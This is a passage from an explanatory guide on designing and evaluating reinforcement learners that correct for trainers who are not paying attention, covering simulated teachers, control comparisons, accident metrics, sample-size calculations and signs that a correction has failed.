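None of these teachers has lapses that continue from one pair to the next, because each answer depends only on the current pair and chance. The Skip teacher is the most like an absent trainer, but it skips a pair because both clips are poor, while an absent trainer misses good clips too. On a difficult walking task, agents even learned more from the Skip teacher than from the Oracle.

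The Mistake teacher is still a useful control. A trainer who watches 80% of the time, always judges correctly while watching, and otherwise guesses will, like the Mistake teacher, be wrong 10% of the time. Running the same learner with both would show how much harm comes from errors occurring in clusters. The designer could build the inattentive trainer from B-Pref's formula, in which a constant β sets how closely choices follow the true reward. Setting β to 0 during a lapse makes the answers random.

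Newer work simulates more kinds of error, but not this kind of lapse. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* adapts the B-Pref teachers to label single recordings as good or bad by comparing each recording's score with a threshold. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) simulates teachers whose mistakes depend on the clips they compare, such as mistakes made because two clips look alike.

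*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) mixes reliable experts with random and adversarial ones. With two reliable experts and three random ones, a walking agent did poorly after 500 to 1,000 comparisons but well after 3,000 to 5,000. More comparisons did not bring the same improvement when adversarial experts dominated. Each expert's reliability stays fixed, so a bad expert is in effect a trainer whose lapse never ends, while a mistake in B-Pref lasts for one answer. Most real lapses last longer than one answer but eventually end.

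The share of wrong answers is also a poor measure of how much harm they do. Li and colleagues used a small vision-language model as the teacher for Cart Pole, and it chose wrongly 46% of the time. The agent scored −201, compared with −2,237 when the same share of errors was random. Most of the model's mistakes were on nearly identical images, where a wrong choice does little harm.

The settings for some simulated trainers come from human data. *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses the 48% accuracy and 27% availability from a human trial, then halves both to create a pessimistic version. If the only marks are "good" and "bad", a trainer who isn't looking would be right about 50% of the time, so an accuracy of 24% represents one who has misunderstood the task.

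It is better to check a simulated trainer against people directly, including when they stay silent. *TellOnce* (2026) does this for simulated users who correct coding agents. Its test used 790 moments from five AI researchers' sessions, 357 where the researcher corrected the agent and 433 similar ones where they didn't. The simulated user identified the specific preference behind a correction 67% of the time. A designer could run the same kind of test on an hour of video of someone training a robot.

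### Choosing comparisons

The most basic comparison is with the same learner without the correction. The designer should also run a version that knows the true attention state, and one that discards every mark unless the detector is nearly certain the trainer was watching. Suppose the average rewards are as follows (these figures are invented):

| Learner | Reward |
|---|---|
| No correction | 60 |
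| Discards all doubtful feedback | 72 |
| Corrected, using a detector that is wrong 10% of the time | 75 |
| Corrected, told the true attention state | 85 |

The correction gains 15 points. Simply discarding doubtful marks would have gained 12, so the more elaborate treatment of those marks adds only 3. Detector errors reduce the score by 10 points, so a better camera would help more than a better formula. If the learner that knew the true state had also scored 60, the problem would be in how the correction uses attention, and a better camera would not help.

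All four learners should also train with someone who always pays attention. Any gain that remains, like the 6% by which AMPS beat policy shaping under constant attention, can't come from handling the trainer's inattention.

Another control is to give the learner a different trainer's attention record, much as Knox and colleagues paired trainers in their Tetris experiment. The lapses in that record are realistic, but they don't line up with those of the learner's own trainer. If the correction works equally well with either record, its benefit doesn't come from knowing when the learner's own trainer was watching.

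Every learner in the comparison needs equally careful tuning. If a designer tunes only the new method, any improvement may come from the tuning rather than the correction. Lee and colleagues optimised each algorithm's settings separately for each task.

### What to measure

The designer should report the robot's reward separately for watched and unwatched episodes. An AMPS robot experiments in front of its trainer, so it may earn less while watched and more while alone, and a single total could hide both changes. The designer should also compare methods at the same stage of training, because comparing a robot's watched episodes with its own later, unwatched ones would confuse the effect of attention with that of practice.

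Harmful actions that the robot takes while the trainer isn't watching need to be counted separately from total reward. In the cup-pushing task, the robot loses 125 points when a cup falls and 1 point for an ordinary push. A robot that uses five fewer pushes per episode can drop one extra cup every 25 episodes without lowering its total reward.

Rare accidents are hard to count in a study with people. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues limited each episode to 20 pushes and left the robot alone for six episodes per person. With five people per method, each method had at most 600 unwatched pushes. Even if none had caused a fall, the true rate could still have been as high as one in 200 (3/600, the usual 95% upper limit for zero events). Simulation is therefore better for comparing accident rates.

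The third drawback is the demand on the trainer's time, which includes minutes spent watching, interruptions and other work left undone, such as the word copying in the Active AMPS study. A method that increases reward by 5% by requiring twice as much attention may not be an improvement. Designers can compare methods at equal attention, or plot reward against minutes watched.

A test of a reward model should record both the quality of the answers the model selects and the gaps between its scores, because measuring accuracy alone missed most of the damage in Wu's experiments.

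### How many people a study needs

Gains measured with simulated teachers may shrink with human ones. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests the same method with both. With human teachers, the average score fell only from 78.6 to 75.5, but the score on one walking task fell from 108.1 to 90.8.

To plan a study, the designer first needs the effect size d, which is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within a group. Researchers commonly aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size if it exists. For two separate groups and the usual 5% significance threshold, the number of people per group is about

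2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 15.7 / d²

plus one when the groups are small. Bartlett, Edmunds and colleagues (2022), in *Have I Got the Power?*, give 64 per group for d = 0.5, which matches.

The AMPS robot study produced very different effect sizes in the lab and in simulation. In the lab, the two methods' average areas under the learning curve differed by 54, with a combined standard deviation of 266, for an effect size (d) of 0.2. In the simulated training that followed, they differed by 1,388, with a combined standard deviation of 987, for a d of 1.4.

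| Difference to detect | d | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| AMPS, later simulated training | 1.4 | About 9 |
| Half a standard deviation | 0.5 | 64 |
| AMPS, in the lab | 0.2 | About 390 |

The study's own test statistics imply slightly smaller effects, 1.26 and 0.18, which would take about 11 and 480 people per group to detect. The discrepancy disappears if the researchers divided by the number of people in each group, rather than that number minus one, when calculating standard deviations. In groups of five, this makes the standard deviations about 11% too small.

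Neither effect is a safe basis for planning. With five people per group, the lab result is compatible with AMPS being anywhere from 1.1 standard deviations worse to 1.4 better. For the later result, the range is from 0.1 worse to 2.6 better. The later figure also averages 100 simulated runs per person, which removes most of the luck in learning, so nine people would not be enough to find the same difference in single runs on a real robot.

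A designer should plan the study around the smallest improvement that would justify using the correction. If that is half a standard deviation, a study with five people per group would have about an 11% chance of detecting it. Bartlett and colleagues calculate that even 30 per group would give slightly less than a 50% chance. They add that effects detected in small studies tend to be overestimates. Only 5 of the 68 experiments they examined from two robotics conferences reported a power analysis.

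Having each person train both versions can reduce the number of people needed. If the two scores correlate at 0.5 across people, a study can detect a difference of half a standard deviation with 34 people in total instead of 128. People may be tired or more skilled by the time they train the second version, so half of them should start with each.

Effects on the trainer's time may be much easier to detect than effects on learning. In the word-copying study, the difference between Active AMPS and people choosing their own times was 1.3 times the standard deviation of the individual differences. About seven people would be enough to detect an effect that large.

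### Staged and natural inattention

Kessler Faulkner and colleagues knew exactly when nobody was watching the robot because they sent people behind a curtain. They chose the times in advance, so the absences could not depend on the robot's behavior. Staged absence is therefore a good test of how a robot should act once the trainer's absence is known.

Hiding the trainer behind a curtain gives much weaker evidence about distraction, because someone behind a curtain sees nothing and presses nothing, while a distracted trainer may glance up, hear a cup fall, or press "good" out of habit. Natural lapses also tend to start gradually and may come when the robot is doing something dull. In the AMPS study, people weren't distracted from the task. Their survey asked them to judge every possible action from all 48 squares of the table, which may have made their later feedback more consistent.

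The word-copying task that Kessler Faulkner and colleagues used in 2019 was closer to ordinary life, because people had other work to do within earshot of the robot. But in two of the three rounds the robot told them when to watch.

A designer could first test the learning rule in a staged study, using the true attention state. A second study could give people a competing task, let them keep their phones, and leave the feedback buttons active throughout. Observers who don't know which method the robot is using could label attention from video afterwards. The robot should use only its own detector's output, because a result that depends on the observers' labels would not carry over to a home.

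### Signs of failure

A correction can work on the errors its designer had in mind and fail on others. Li and colleagues tested RIME, a filter that its developers built for random errors. It keeps preferences that match its own predictions and flips some that don't. With 40% of labels wrong, a simulated running robot scored 309 when the errors were random and almost zero when they fell on similar clips that the reward model was already unsure about. But on a walking task with 30% of labels wrong, errors on similar clips did less harm than random ones.

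Li and colleagues also compared RIME with three learners that have no filter, and report that RIME was the best of the four in 6%, 37% and 44% of cases on three tasks. If all four were equally good, each would be the best in 25% of cases, so only the first task suggests that RIME was worse than having no filter.

Several results should make a designer suspect that a correction has failed:

| Result | Likely explanation |
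|---|---|
| It helps with short lapses but not long ones | It treats marks from one lapse as independent evidence |
| It helps when lapses are silent but not when they bring constant praise | It handles missing feedback but trusts careless marks |
| It does worse than no correction when the trainer always watches | It discards good feedback |
| Reward rises, but so do accidents while unwatched | Small gains are hiding serious mistakes |
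| Learning improves only when the trainer watches longer | The gain comes from extra attention |

It is especially important to test whether the gains survive detector errors, because the robot will never have a perfect detector. In the invented example, the corrected learner scored 85 with perfect information and 75 with a detector that was wrong 10% of the time. If its score kept falling at that rate, it would drop to 60, the score without any correction, at an error rate of 25%. The robot bartender's posture rule was wrong on 32% of frames in new videos. With a detector that poor, the learner in the example would do better without the correction.
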